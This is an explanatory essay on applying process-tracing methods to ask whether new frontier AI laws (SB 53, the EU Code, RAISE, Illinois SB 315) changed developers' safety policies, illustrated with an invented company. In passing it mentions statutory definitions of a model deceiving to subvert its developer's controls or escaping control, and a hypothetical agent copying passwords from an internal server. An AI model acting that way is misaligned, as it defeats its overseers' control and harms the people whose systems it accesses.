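# Process tracing of how individual frontier AI developers respond to new AI rules

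## The question, the rules and the documents

Process tracing is a method for finding causes inside a single case. The investigator lists the possible explanations for an outcome, works out what traces each would have left, and looks for those traces in the dated record. Political scientists developed the method in studies of wars, elections and government decisions, but it can also be used to investigate how AI companies respond to regulation. Since 2025, California, the European Union and other jurisdictions have imposed new rules on frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. When one of these companies changes how it tests its models, what it discloses or what its safety policy commits it to, process tracing can help investigators judge whether a rule caused the change or the company would have made it anyway.

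Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is one example. It published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. On 1 January 2026 California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came into force and required large developers to have a public framework for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic had already published a policy on catastrophic risk in September 2023, more than two years before any statute required one, and it had supported the bill, so the timing alone doesn't show that the law led to the framework. The law may have produced only a new title and a deadline. It may have led the company to write down things it already did, or to start doing new things. It may also have turned a promise that Anthropic could withdraw at will into one that the state can enforce, which would be a real change even if the wording stayed the same.

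*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011), a teaching article for political scientists, defines the method as "the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence", chosen and interpreted in light of the investigator's hypotheses. Evidence is diagnostic when it fits one explanation better than another. Collier's running example is the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which each suspect is a hypothesis. The dog in the stable did nothing in the night, which suggests that it knew the intruder but doesn't prove who he was. The method sorts such clues into kinds of test according to their strength. Collier also stresses description, because an investigator can't explain a sequence of events without first describing each step. The work therefore begins with "good snapshots at a series of specific moments". For an AI company, that means establishing what its policy committed it to on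 particular dates before asking why the policy changed.

Statistics offers little help with so few companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts only twelve with a published safety policy in December 2025. (METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models.) SB 53 took effect on the same day for every company it covers, and the companies it leaves out are a poor comparison group because they are smaller or further from the frontier. But frontier developers produce many of the documents that process tracing needs, such as numbered versions of policies, reports on each model and letters to legislators.

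Companies and lawmakers also influence each other, and Collier names reciprocal causation among the problems that process tracing can help with. The companies' policies came first, and lawmakers borrowed from them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS that compares state and international rules, describes a "complex coevolution between governments and companies" and finds that the more burdensome state bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. A company's policy may therefore match a statute closely because its drafters had read policies like that one.

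### Frameworks, system cards and compliance documents

A safety framework is a company's public policy on how it tests for and handles catastrophic risk. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Most frameworks follow an if-then pattern. The company names a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, tests its models for it, and commits to stronger safeguards if a model has it.

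According to METR, which introduced the idea in 2023, the first such policy appeared in September of that year. In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish one by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve policies had been published. All twelve describe safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates, and eleven cover the security of model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy and run). Fewer make the harder commitments. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, eight set conditions for halting development, and seven commit the company to testing that draws out a model's full capabilities.

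A system card is a company's account of the tests, results and safeguards for one model, published when the model is released. An investigator who wants to know whether testing changed has to read it together with the company's framework, which sets out what the company committed to do.

The third kind, the compliance document, appeared with the new laws and is a separate text that a company publishes to meet a legal duty, such as Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework. SB 53 doesn't require a separate text, so a company could instead extend its existing safety framework to cover the topics the law lists. One plausible reason for keeping two documents is that the law binds a company to the framework it publishes under the law, so a second document lets the company choose which commitments it can be penalized for breaking. This is a guess about motive and needs evidence.

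A document's title does not show which kind it is. Microsoft and OpenAI each have a document called the Frontier Governance Framework, but Microsoft's is a safety framework, which METR lists among the twelve, and OpenAI's is a compliance document.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers two groups. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including both the original training run and later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" and its affiliates also had combined gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large developers. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), citing outside estimates, reported in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that few models were over the computing threshold in October 2025. Recent models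 from OpenAI and xAI were, and Singer and Phillips-Robins expected other major laboratories to follow soon.

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework for catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics. Capability thresholds, mitigations, the security of unreleased weights and the use of outside assessors are familiar from the voluntary policies. Two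 other required topics, risks from the company's internal use of its own models and responses to critical safety incidents, were less prominent in those policies, and METR's list of nine common elements has no heading for either. These are sensible places to look for the law's effect. The statute's list has no item on halting development, so a company could drop a commitment to do so and still cover all ten topics.

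The list sets the topics a company must cover, but the company decides what to say about them. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), developers simply have to explain "whether and how they assess, mitigate, and manage catastrophic risks". A company can therefore comply by describing what it already does. Every case under SB 53 could thus involve relabelling, which means presenting an existing or planned practice as a response to the law.

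A company that then fails to comply with its own framework commits a violation. The company must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a "material modification" it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute does not define "material" or specify what counts as a justification. The clause is still useful to an investigator because it requires the company to explain a change publicly, near the time it makes it. Secondary accounts can be imprecise about this duty. The National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) describes a duty to update the framework within 30 days of any material change and omits the justification. Under the statute, the 30 days start when the company modifies the framework's text, not when its models or the world change.

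SB 53 also requires a company to publish a transparency report with every new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer's report must summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement. Companies can therefore comply with the law through a document they used to publish voluntarily, and its appearance need not change.

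Other duties involve reports that are not published. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Deception by a model can count without any injury, but only if the model used it to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. The incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from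 the state's public records law, though the public will get an anonymised annual digest of the incidents starting on 1 January 2027. If SB 53 has had its largest effect on what companies do internally, outsiders may be unable to see it.

The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For the smallest company in the "large" group, one maximum fine is under 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Violations can add up, but anyone who claims that the fine itself changed what a company the size of Microsoft did would need to explain how. Publicity, or liability for false statements (which the act also prohibits), is a more believable mechanism.

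The dates of SB 53's drafts matter because companies may have responded to provisions that were later dropped. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, had carried a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53*, an entry in a database of AI laws, gives 7 January 2025 as the date of the new proposal. In September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that legislators had since dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. A company that prepared for SB 53 in the summer of 2025 was therefore preparing for a tougher law than the one Newsom signed on 29 September. The draft's audit requirement, which the final act lacks, could explain why a company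 hired an auditor that August.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act sets binding duties for providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code), published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to meet them. A company that signs can show compliance by adhering to the Code, while one that declines must show compliance with the same duties in some other way. Asking whether the EU Code changed a company's conduct is therefore slightly different from asking whether the AI Act did, and for a company that never signed, only the question about the Act makes much sense.

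The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers much of the same ground as SB 53. Signatories write a framework, keep a changelog of how and why they revise it, and send the framework and its updates to the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for general-purpose AI. In places the Code is more specific than SB 53. METR quotes a measure under which signatories define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, whereas SB 53 says only that thresholds "may include" several tiers. The Code's scope is also wider. CSIS notes that the EU sets lower thresholds for coverage, can designate smaller models directly, and counts large-scale manipulation and violations of rights among the risks. If a company adds a section on manipulation to its framework, the Code seems a likelier source than SB 53, but the company might just as readily have copied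 a competitor, since Google DeepMind's framework had such a category by December 2025.

California's justifications go on a public website. The Code's updates go to the AI Office, and an outside researcher may never see them.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained its powers to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. Those powers include fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The gap lets an investigator rule out an immediate threat of fines as the reason a company acted in the summer of 2025, though the company may well have had the later date in mind.

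### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act twice. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Hochul signed it on 19 December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, as Loring (2026) explains in *New York's RAISE Act*. The December statute defined covered developers by the cost of their computing. The agreed amendments replaced that test with a $500 million revenue threshold and lowered the penalties, and Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The amending text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals and replaces the whole earlier article, so the December statute never took effect.

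The final act begins to apply on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to implement, publish and follow a framework, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and will also have to file disclosures and report safety incidents. The deadline for incident reports is 72 hours, according to CSIS, compared with 15 days in California. BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, lists the amending bill's penalties as up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make further rules, so the duties may grow without another vote.

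Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From that date, a large developer needs a current disclosure statement on file with the state to operate a frontier model there. The framework duty starts on 1 January 2028. The framework's ten topics, as listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, follow California's almost word for word. Incident reports are due within 72 hours, and penalties match New York's.

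Illinois requires an audit that neither California nor New York does. Every year from 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party to check its compliance. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. If a company already under SB 53 publishes a framework in 2028, that will be almost no evidence of the Illinois law's effect, because the California duty would explain it equally well. A first annual compliance audit in 2028 would be much easier to attribute to the Illinois law.

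Illinois also shows that a bill's filing date can be misleading. LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a log of SB 315's progress, gives its filing date as 24 January 2025, which makes the bill nearly as old as SB 53. Its title at filing was "BUSINESS-TECH", it then sat idle for a year, and its first floor amendment dates from 11 May 2026. The bill was most likely a placeholder until senators put the AI text into it that month, and it passed both houses by the end of May. No company could have been responding to its audit rule in 2025.

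### The dates together

Dates after early October 2026 are those the laws set for the future.

| Rule | Proposal | Signature or adoption | Duties take effect | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 7 January 2025; narrowed by September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Attorney General, from 1 January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 (the Act as a whole) | June 2024; EU Code published July 2025 | 2 August 2025 | Commission, from 2 August 2026 |
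| New York RAISE Act | Passed the legislature June 2025 | 19 December 2025; final version 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Filed 24 January 2025; AI text probably from May 2026 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 | Attorney General, as each duty begins |

Between June 2025 and January 2026, the EU's duties began, SB 53 was signed and took effect, and RAISE was passed and signed. A developer's policy change in that period can follow several rules at once, which makes it hard to tell which rule prompted it. CSIS also describes an executive order of December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so a company might also have expected state duties not to last.

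### What earlier studies measured

Research on these documents has mostly compared their contents. METR recorded which of nine elements each of the twelve policies contained, and set passages from the policies beside the matching provisions of SB 53 and the EU Code. CSIS made a similar comparison of six state bills, the EU Code's safety chapter, the Seoul commitments and a transparency proposal from Anthropic. It found four obligations in all nine documents: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Other work compares successive versions of a single framework to find silent changes, which are material revisions that the company's own account of an update leaves out.

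These comparisons show what the texts have in common, but not why any company wrote what it did. METR's side-by-side passages would look much the same whether a company had adapted its policy to the law or legislators had modelled the law on the company's policy. CSIS comes closer to a causal claim when it describes coevolution. Its one concrete piece of evidence is that Anthropic published its proposal while the main state bills were under discussion, with the stated aim of informing legislators. But CSIS makes the claim about governments and industry in general. It does not examine a specific change at one company and test whether the law or something else caused it.

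METR's survey is still useful as a baseline. The December 2025 edition records the version of each policy METR examined (2.2 for Anthropic's, 2 for OpenAI's, 3.0 for Google DeepMind's) in the last month before SB 53 took effect. The baseline is imperfect because Newsom had signed the act more than two months earlier and the EU's duties had applied since August, so some of what METR recorded as existing practice may already have been a response to the rules.

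## Stating the causal claim and its rivals

"SB 53 changed Anthropic" is too vague to test. It could mean that Anthropic published a document it would otherwise never have written, or only that it published the document sooner. Mahoney (2012) states the basic question about a single case as "Was X a cause of Y in case Z?", and a claim about a company and a law should specify all three terms. X should be one provision, since a single act can contain duties with different effects. Y is a particular change, and Z is one company over a stated period. The claim also needs a counterfactual, meaning what the company would have done in that period without the provision.

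Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021) explain in *Understanding Bayesianism* that to judge whether evidence favours a hypothesis, an investigator has to "mentally inhabit" the world in which the hypothesis is true and ask how likely the evidence would be there. Nobody can do that with a claim as vague as "X matters", because it leaves open how much X matters and how it works.

Larkfield is an invented company big enough to count as a large developer under SB 53. Version 2 of its safety framework, from February 2025, covers only the models it releases to customers. On 15 December 2025, Larkfield publishes version 3. A new section commits the company to assessing every three months whether its own staff's use of its models could contribute to a catastrophe. Larkfield also drops an old promise to halt training if a model crosses a danger threshold before safeguards are ready.

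A testable claim about the new section would be that SB 53's requirement to cover internal use led Larkfield to add it between the act's signature in September 2025 and its date of effect in January 2026, and that version 3 would have had no such section without the requirement. The three-month interval for assessments needs a separate claim, because the framework duty sets no interval. The interval probably comes from SB 53's separate duty to send the state regular summaries of the assessments.

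### Choosing the counterfactual

Collier uses the term "contrast space" for the alternatives that an investigator compares with what happened. Whether a rule explains a developer's action can depend on which alternative the investigator chooses. SB 53 may explain why Larkfield published a section in December rather than the following June, but not why it published one at all.

The investigator must also decide how much law to remove in the counterfactual. Imagining SB 53 without its internal-use topic takes little guesswork. Imagining no SB 53 means guessing what California would have passed instead, and imagining no frontier AI law anywhere means guessing how the industry would have developed without it. It is usually best to remove only as much law as the claim requires.

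*Process-Tracing Research Designs* (Ricks and Liu, 2018), a checklist for students, adds two points. The alternative must be something the company could plausibly have done, because if only one outcome was possible there is no choice to trace. And a counterfactual helps an investigator work out what data to collect, but it isn't evidence. An investigator who writes that Larkfield "would never have done this voluntarily" still has to find evidence, such as the company's plans from before the bill or how version 3 treats risks that the statute leaves out. If Larkfield also added sections on several of those risks, it was probably widening its framework anyway.

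Starting from the law carries some risk, because an investigator who begins with SB 53 and looks for its effects will tend to notice only changes that SB 53 could explain. One who begins with everything that changed in version 3 also has to account for the lost promise to halt training. Blatter (2012), in *Taking Terminology and Timing Seriously*, reserves the name "causal-process tracing" for studies that start from an outcome and ask what made it possible, as distinct from studies that ask whether a given factor made a difference. That is stricter than Mahoney's formula, which lets the investigator begin with a suspected cause, but starting from the outcome is good practice here.

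### Four things a law may cause

A law may cause a change. It may also determine when the change happens, what the new text contains, or whether a commitment becomes stronger or weaker. These four effects need separate evidence, and a law can have one without the others.

Suppose Larkfield's safety team had already planned an internal-use section for mid-2026. SB 53 may then have brought the section forward by six months, but it did not cause the section to exist. A law can also delay a revision if a company holds back the finished text until legislators settle the law's wording.

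On content, Wang (2026) argues that different causes can produce the same general outcome but leave different features in it, so an investigator can compare those features with what each explanation predicts. Many things might lead Larkfield to write about internal use, but fewer would lead it to choose three months. Zhu (2026) gives a real example in *Silent Revision*, a study of how developers revise their frameworks. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework commits the company to publishing a changelog with justifications within thirty days of a material update, which is almost word for word what SB 53 requires. The match is good evidence that the clause came from SB 53. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic would otherwise have left its revisions unexplained, since the company has also published marked-up comparisons of new versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since version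 2.2.

An investigator should judge direction one commitment at a time. Zhu follows each commitment from one version to the next and records whether the company kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. A change counts as material if it alters at least one of six things:

- the commitment's scope
- its threshold or trigger
- who must act
- how strong the obligation is
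- what the company will disclose
- the consequence that follows

Larkfield gained one commitment and lost another, so whether SB 53 strengthened its framework has no single answer. Zhu also found that 75 per cent of the changes traced across twelve pairs of successive versions weakened or removed a commitment. The promise to halt training disappeared two weeks before SB 53 took effect, but if weakening is that common, the timing may be a coincidence.

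### Text, practice and relabelling

A company can change its written policy without changing what its staff do, or the reverse. Zhu draws on sociological work on how organisations "decouple" the formal structure they display from what they do. If Larkfield's engineers had been checking internal use every month since the spring of 2025, the new commitment would strengthen the policy without changing practice. If the engineers later checked less often, at the published interval, practice would become weaker after the policy had become stronger.

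Claims about practice therefore need different sources. Zhu leaves system cards out of the study because they report what a company did at one point in time, but for claims about practice, they are worth reading for that same reason.

If Larkfield announces monthly checks it already ran as a response to SB 53, it is relabelling them. Relabelling competes with the claim that the law changed practice, but not with the claim that it changed the text, because Larkfield might never have written the checks down without a duty to do so. Relabelling doesn't imply bad faith, since SB 53 allows it. A company may also do the opposite and present a legally required measure as its own initiative.

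### The steps from law to conduct

People inside the company have to take several steps before a provision changes what engineers do. Ricks and Liu recommend drawing these steps as a causal graph, marking each point where someone's choice could have changed the result and noting what else they could have chosen. The graph for Larkfield looks roughly like this.

| Step | Trace it should leave if SB 53 drove the change | What Larkfield could have done instead |
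|---|---|---|
| Legal reading: lawyers decide which duties apply | A memo or outside advice on the internal-use provisions | Decide that version 2 was enough |
| Comparison: staff set the duties against current practice | A list of gaps that includes internal use | Find no gap |
| Drafting | Drafts that use the statute's terms, with comments citing it | Write one general paragraph |
| Approval by executives or the board | Minutes or a sign-off that mention the January deadline | Wait for the next planned revision |
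| Publication | A dated version and the company's account of it | Publish a separate compliance document |
| Practice: teams carry out the assessments | Schedules, assigned staff, results in system cards, summaries sent to the state | Carry on as before |

Outsiders can normally see publication and a little of the practice. Writing down the other steps still helps the investigator decide what to ask a former employee and what to look for if a lawsuit releases internal documents.

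The order of the steps can rule out some causal claims. If the safety team had finished its draft before anyone at Larkfield knew of the provision, the provision didn't cause the draft, although lawyers may have altered the draft later. The steps at real companies won't be this easy to put in order. A company that campaigned for or against a bill will have read its provisions while legislators were still changing them, and may have started its own draft in the same month.

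### Anticipation

Larkfield published version 3 before SB 53 took effect, but SB 53 could still have caused it, because companies respond to the expectation that a rule will apply. A company may act on that expectation when a legislator introduces the bill, when the governor signs it, when the duties begin, or when the state first enforces them.

Each date fits a different kind of change. A company that acts on the bill is working from a draft and expects it to pass, which would have looked unlikely in early 2025, a few months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. A company that acts after the signature knows the final text and that the bill has become law. One that moves in the last weeks before the duties begin is probably working to the deadline, and one that waits for the first enforcement action seems to care more about the penalty than the duty. Some companies may also act early to try to persuade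 legislators that no law is necessary, in which case the bill is a cause of the change even though the company isn't trying to comply with it.

Because companies can act in anticipation of a law, the legal explanation is too easy to defend. SB 53 was either pending or enacted from January 2025 onwards, so a determined investigator could attribute almost any later change to it. Before looking at the evidence, the investigator should specify which date the company was supposedly responding to. The relevant provision must also have been in the bill by that date, which, as with the Illinois bill, means checking the successive drafts as well as the filing date.

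Blatter counts closeness in time between a cause and its consequence as an important kind of evidence. It is less useful than usual for laws, because companies know months ahead when a law will take effect, and one that had already planned a revision may find it convenient to publish on that date.

### The rival explanations

The same section in version 3 could have come about in at least eight other ways.

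- Another law may have prompted it. Larkfield has signed the EU Code, and New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025.
- Larkfield may have been late in keeping a voluntary pledge, such as the one that companies made in Seoul in 2024.
- Its models may have become more capable. If the newest one can work unattended for a day on Larkfield's own code, internal use has become riskier whatever legislators do. The revision should then follow the arrival of the model and not the progress of the bill.
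- An incident may have alarmed the company, for instance an agent that copied passwords from an internal server in October.
- Competitors may have published similar sections, leaving Larkfield's framework looking thin.
- An investor, insurer or large customer may have made the section a condition of a deal.
- The safety team may have planned it already. A plan made while the bill was pending might itself be anticipation, so its date needs checking against the date of the provision.
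- Larkfield may have relabelled checks that its engineers were already doing.

Nobody can pursue all eight with equal effort. Ricks and Liu advise starting with simple explanations that connect closely to the outcome, and always testing the favoured one alongside at least one rival. A timeline helps narrow the list, because a researcher can set aside any rival with no event before 15 December. Ricks and Liu would begin the timeline when the suspected cause first appears, which for SB 53 means January 2025. That is too late here because it leaves out the Seoul pledge and any plan older than the bill.

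Some of these rival explanations may also be part of the law's effect. If a competitor added its section to comply with SB 53 and Larkfield copied the competitor, the law affected Larkfield indirectly.

### How explanations relate to each other

Evidence for a rival explanation does not automatically count against the law as an explanation. Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, points out that guidance on process tracing had dealt explicitly only with explanations that exclude each other, which are "exceedingly rare" in social science. Zaks reanalysed a study of the Fashoda Crisis, an Anglo-French confrontation of 1898, and showed that the same evidence can lead to new and sometimes contradictory conclusions once the investigator considers how the explanations relate. Explanations can relate in four ways. The exercises in *Teaching Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) define three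 of them, drawing on an earlier article by Zaks, and Bennett and colleagues quote a definition of the fourth.

If two explanations are mutually exclusive, accepting one means rejecting the other. For example, either Larkfield's board approved the final wording before anyone there had heard of SB 53, or somebody drafted that wording in response to the act.

Coincident explanations work independently of each other. For example, Larkfield might have written about internal use both because an insurer pressed it to and because of SB 53. An email from the insurer would confirm the insurer's influence but would not be evidence for or against the law's influence.

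Congruent explanations interact to produce the outcome. The password incident might have convinced Larkfield's engineers that they needed the section, while SB 53 gave them a deadline that the executives couldn't ignore. In that case, proving that the incident mattered would also prove half of the legal explanation.

An inclusive explanation extends another explanation. For example, "SB 53 caused the section" might be extended to "SB 53 caused the section because investors feared the publicity of a violation". Evidence that investors were nervous then helps to explain how a law with small fines had any force, although it can look at first like support for a rival explanation.

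Collier notes that placing two explanations in one of these categories depends on assumptions and background knowledge. The category also depends on which of the four effects is being explained. For example, an earlier plan and SB 53 compete directly as explanations of why the section exists, but the plan can explain its existence while SB 53 explains its date.

Bennett and colleagues dispute much of this. They derive a contradiction from one of Zaks's formulas for congruent explanations and argue that investigators should word hypotheses more carefully so that they don't overlap. Their example is mass protest against dictatorships, which scholars have attributed both to stolen elections and to religious or nationalist leaders outside the regime's control. "Elections matter" and "leaders matter" can both be true, so Bennett and colleagues replace them with five fuller accounts. In two, one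 of the causes is central. In the third, neither cause is enough without the other. In the fourth, leaders are essential and stolen elections enlarge the protests. In the fifth, each cause independently makes protest more likely. All five involve the same two causes, but only one can be true. Bennett and colleagues advise testing the simple accounts first and adding complicated ones only if the evidence requires them.

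The two approaches fit together better than the dispute suggests. An investigator can use Zaks's categories to notice that the insurer and the statute aren't really competing explanations, then reword the hypotheses as Bennett and colleagues advise so that evidence can separate them.

### When either cause would have been enough

Suppose Larkfield's insurer would have withdrawn its cover in January 2026 unless the framework dealt with internal use. Keeping its insurance and complying with SB 53 would each have been enough reason for Larkfield to write the section, so it would still have done so if either reason had been absent. The counterfactual test then gives the absurd result that neither SB 53 nor the insurer caused the section.

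This problem will come up often because SB 53 is binding. When a company would have acted for some other reason, the law would usually have required at least part of the same action. One remedy is to remove both causes in the counterfactual and report that together they made the difference. Another is to ask about a narrower effect, since an insurer and a statute are unlikely to require the same wording by the same day. Tracing the steps can also show that one cause took effect first. If Larkfield drafted and approved the section to satisfy its insurer before its lawyers had looked at the act, the insurer's demand produced the section and SB 53 was a backup cause.

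A backup can still matter to policy. If the insurer later loses interest, SB 53 will keep Larkfield from deleting the topic. But an investigator should not use this to explain why Larkfield wrote the section, because it only explains what keeps the section in place.

### Larkfield's hypotheses and its record

Suppose the timeline leaves SB 53 and the safety team's plan as the two serious candidates for explaining the three-month commitment. The explanations below are worded so that only one can be true.

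| Explanation | What Larkfield does without SB 53's internal-use provisions | What the record should contain |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 alone | Makes no commitment | No plan from before the provisions; a list of gaps that names internal use |
| The plan was enough | Makes the same commitment on the same date | An early draft with the three-month interval and a December deadline |
| Both were necessary | Makes no commitment, because executives keep turning the team down | A rejected proposal, then approval after the signature |
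| The plan, altered by SB 53 | Makes a later commitment with no fixed interval | An early plan with a later date; the interval appears only in late drafts |

Both causes may have been necessary even though SB 53 binds the company, because a vague paragraph on internal use might have satisfied the lawyers if the team had not asked for more. Ricks and Liu advise settling these questions before collecting evidence and returning to them when something unexpected turns up.

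Now suppose the investigator finds a conference talk from December 2024, before Wiener introduced SB 53, in which Larkfield's head of safety said the framework would cover internal use by mid-2026. The investigator also finds a system card from May 2025 that describes monthly checks. The talk counts heavily against "SB 53 alone". The early publication counts against "the plan was enough" because the talk gave a later date, and so does the three-month interval, because the engineers were working to a monthly schedule. The two remaining explanations differ over whether the executives had agreed to the plan. The public record doesn't show this, but a witness or an internal document might.

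The investigator can say that SB 53 probably led Larkfield to make the commitment in December 2025 and to set the interval at three months. The investigator can also say that the law did not lead the company to start checking internal use. It remains unclear whether Larkfield would have made any commitment without the law. The dropped promise to halt training needs a separate causal claim, with its own counterfactual and rival explanations.

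## Hoop tests, smoking-gun tests and their strength

Larkfield's head of safety announced the internal-use section in a conference talk before SB 53 existed, which counted heavily against the claim that the act alone produced the section. Finding no such talk would have supported the claim very little, because most companies don't announce their plans at conferences. Much of the skill in process tracing is recognizing when a piece of evidence would greatly weaken an explanation if found but barely support it if absent, or the reverse.

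In *Hypotheses, Laws, and Theories*, a chapter of a methods guide for political science students, Van Evera (1997) sorts tests by how certain and how unique their predictions are. A prediction is whatever the record should contain if an explanation is true, even if the events are long past. It is certain if the explanation, when true, must produce it, and unique if no other known explanation would. Both properties are matters of degree.

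A hoop test checks a prediction that is certain but not unique. Van Evera's example is whether the accused was in the state on the day of the murder. Someone who was elsewhere is innocent, but plenty of innocent people were there too. A smoking-gun test checks a prediction that is unique but not certain. A suspect seen holding a smoking gun moments after a shooting is almost surely guilty, while one seen without a gun may still have fired it. A doubly decisive test, such as checking a bank camera that films the robbers' faces, has both properties, so its result can establish guilt or innocence. A straw-in-the-wind test has neither property. For example, if Hitler ordered the Holocaust, historians should probably find a written order. They have not found one but agree that he gave the order. Van Evera writes that most predictions political scientists work with are unfortunately of this kind.

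Collier sets out what each result does to the explanation and to its rivals.

| Test | If passed, the explanation is | If passed, rivals are | If failed, the explanation is | If failed, rivals are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Still relevant, not confirmed | Slightly weakened | Slightly weakened | Slightly strengthened |
| Hoop | Still relevant, not confirmed | Somewhat weakened | Eliminated | Somewhat strengthened |
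| Smoking gun | Confirmed | Substantially weakened | Somewhat weakened | Somewhat strengthened |
| Doubly decisive | Confirmed | Eliminated | Eliminated | Substantially strengthened |

"Confirmed" and "eliminated" are ideals, and Collier adds that social scientists can rarely eliminate a hypothesis for good. An investigator can also use probabilities instead of the four labels, since many tests fall between two types.

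In "Silver Blaze", a racehorse has vanished and its trainer, John Straker, has died from a blow that shattered his skull. Collier classes the dog's silence as a straw in the wind. The drugged curry is stronger evidence, because somebody hid opium in the stable boy's supper and only a member of Straker's household could have arranged for the curry that masked it. This is a smoking gun for the claim that the plot began in the household, and it also means that Fitzroy Simpson, a suspect from outside, fails a hoop test. Straker fails a hoop test as a suspect in his own death, because he couldn't have struck himself so hard. The remaining suspect is the horse, and four weaker clues implicate it, including a surgical knife suggesting that Straker meant to injure it. Collier treats the two eliminations and the four clues together as a doubly decisive test.

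Holmes's process of elimination works only if the list of suspects is complete. An investigator who has ruled out seven of eight rival explanations for Larkfield's section can't conclude that the eighth is true, because the real cause may not be on the list.

### How demanding a test is

Hoop tests can vary greatly in difficulty. Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, argues that a hoop test is harder to pass when the condition it requires is rare, and that passing a hard one does support an explanation. The paper's example is the claim that women have high status in the Indian state of Kerala. If they do, female literacy and life expectancy should be high there. Few poor regions met that condition, so the claim gained considerable support when Kerala met it, but it would have gained none if every Indian state had met it.

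The easiest hoop test for a claim that a company changed something because of SB 53 is whether it made the change after the bill appeared. Nearly everything frontier developers have published since January 2025 passes. A harder test, for the claim that the act's deadline determined when Larkfield released version 3 of its framework, is whether the release came before 1 January 2026. Passing would be meaningful evidence if Larkfield had issued every earlier version in February, because a December release would then be unusual, but it would be very little evidence if Larkfield revised its framework every two months.

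Smoking-gun tests also vary in strength. They are easier to pass when the condition that would prove the claim is common, and failing an easy one weakens the claim considerably. Mahoney uses the example of the claim that people in Kerala eat too few calories. Widespread severe undernutrition would prove it. This was common across India, but Kerala had comparatively little, so failing the test weakened the claim more than the table indicates. Similarly, in an industry where companies routinely name the statute behind each new section, a statute probably didn't prompt a section that names none. A leaked email from the chief lawyer would be stronger proof than a citation, but such leaks are so rare that the lack of one is almost no evidence against a statute's influence.

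### Testing the steps in between

Mahoney connects the law to the company's change through an intermediate step, because showing that the law existed and the company changed doesn't link the two. The logic of this step depends on whether the investigator claims the law was necessary or sufficient for the change.

To prove that SB 53 was necessary for a change, the investigator looks for a step that the change required, then shows that this step required SB 53. Larkfield, for example, can't publish a framework without its board's approval. Suppose the board refused the internal-use section twice in the spring of 2025, and the October minutes record that it gave way only because of the act. The minutes would be smoking-gun evidence, because they show that the board wouldn't have approved the section without SB 53. Mahoney finds the same form of argument in Barrington Moore's history of English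 democracy, in which democracy required the removal of the traditional peasantry, and that removal required the enclosure of common land.

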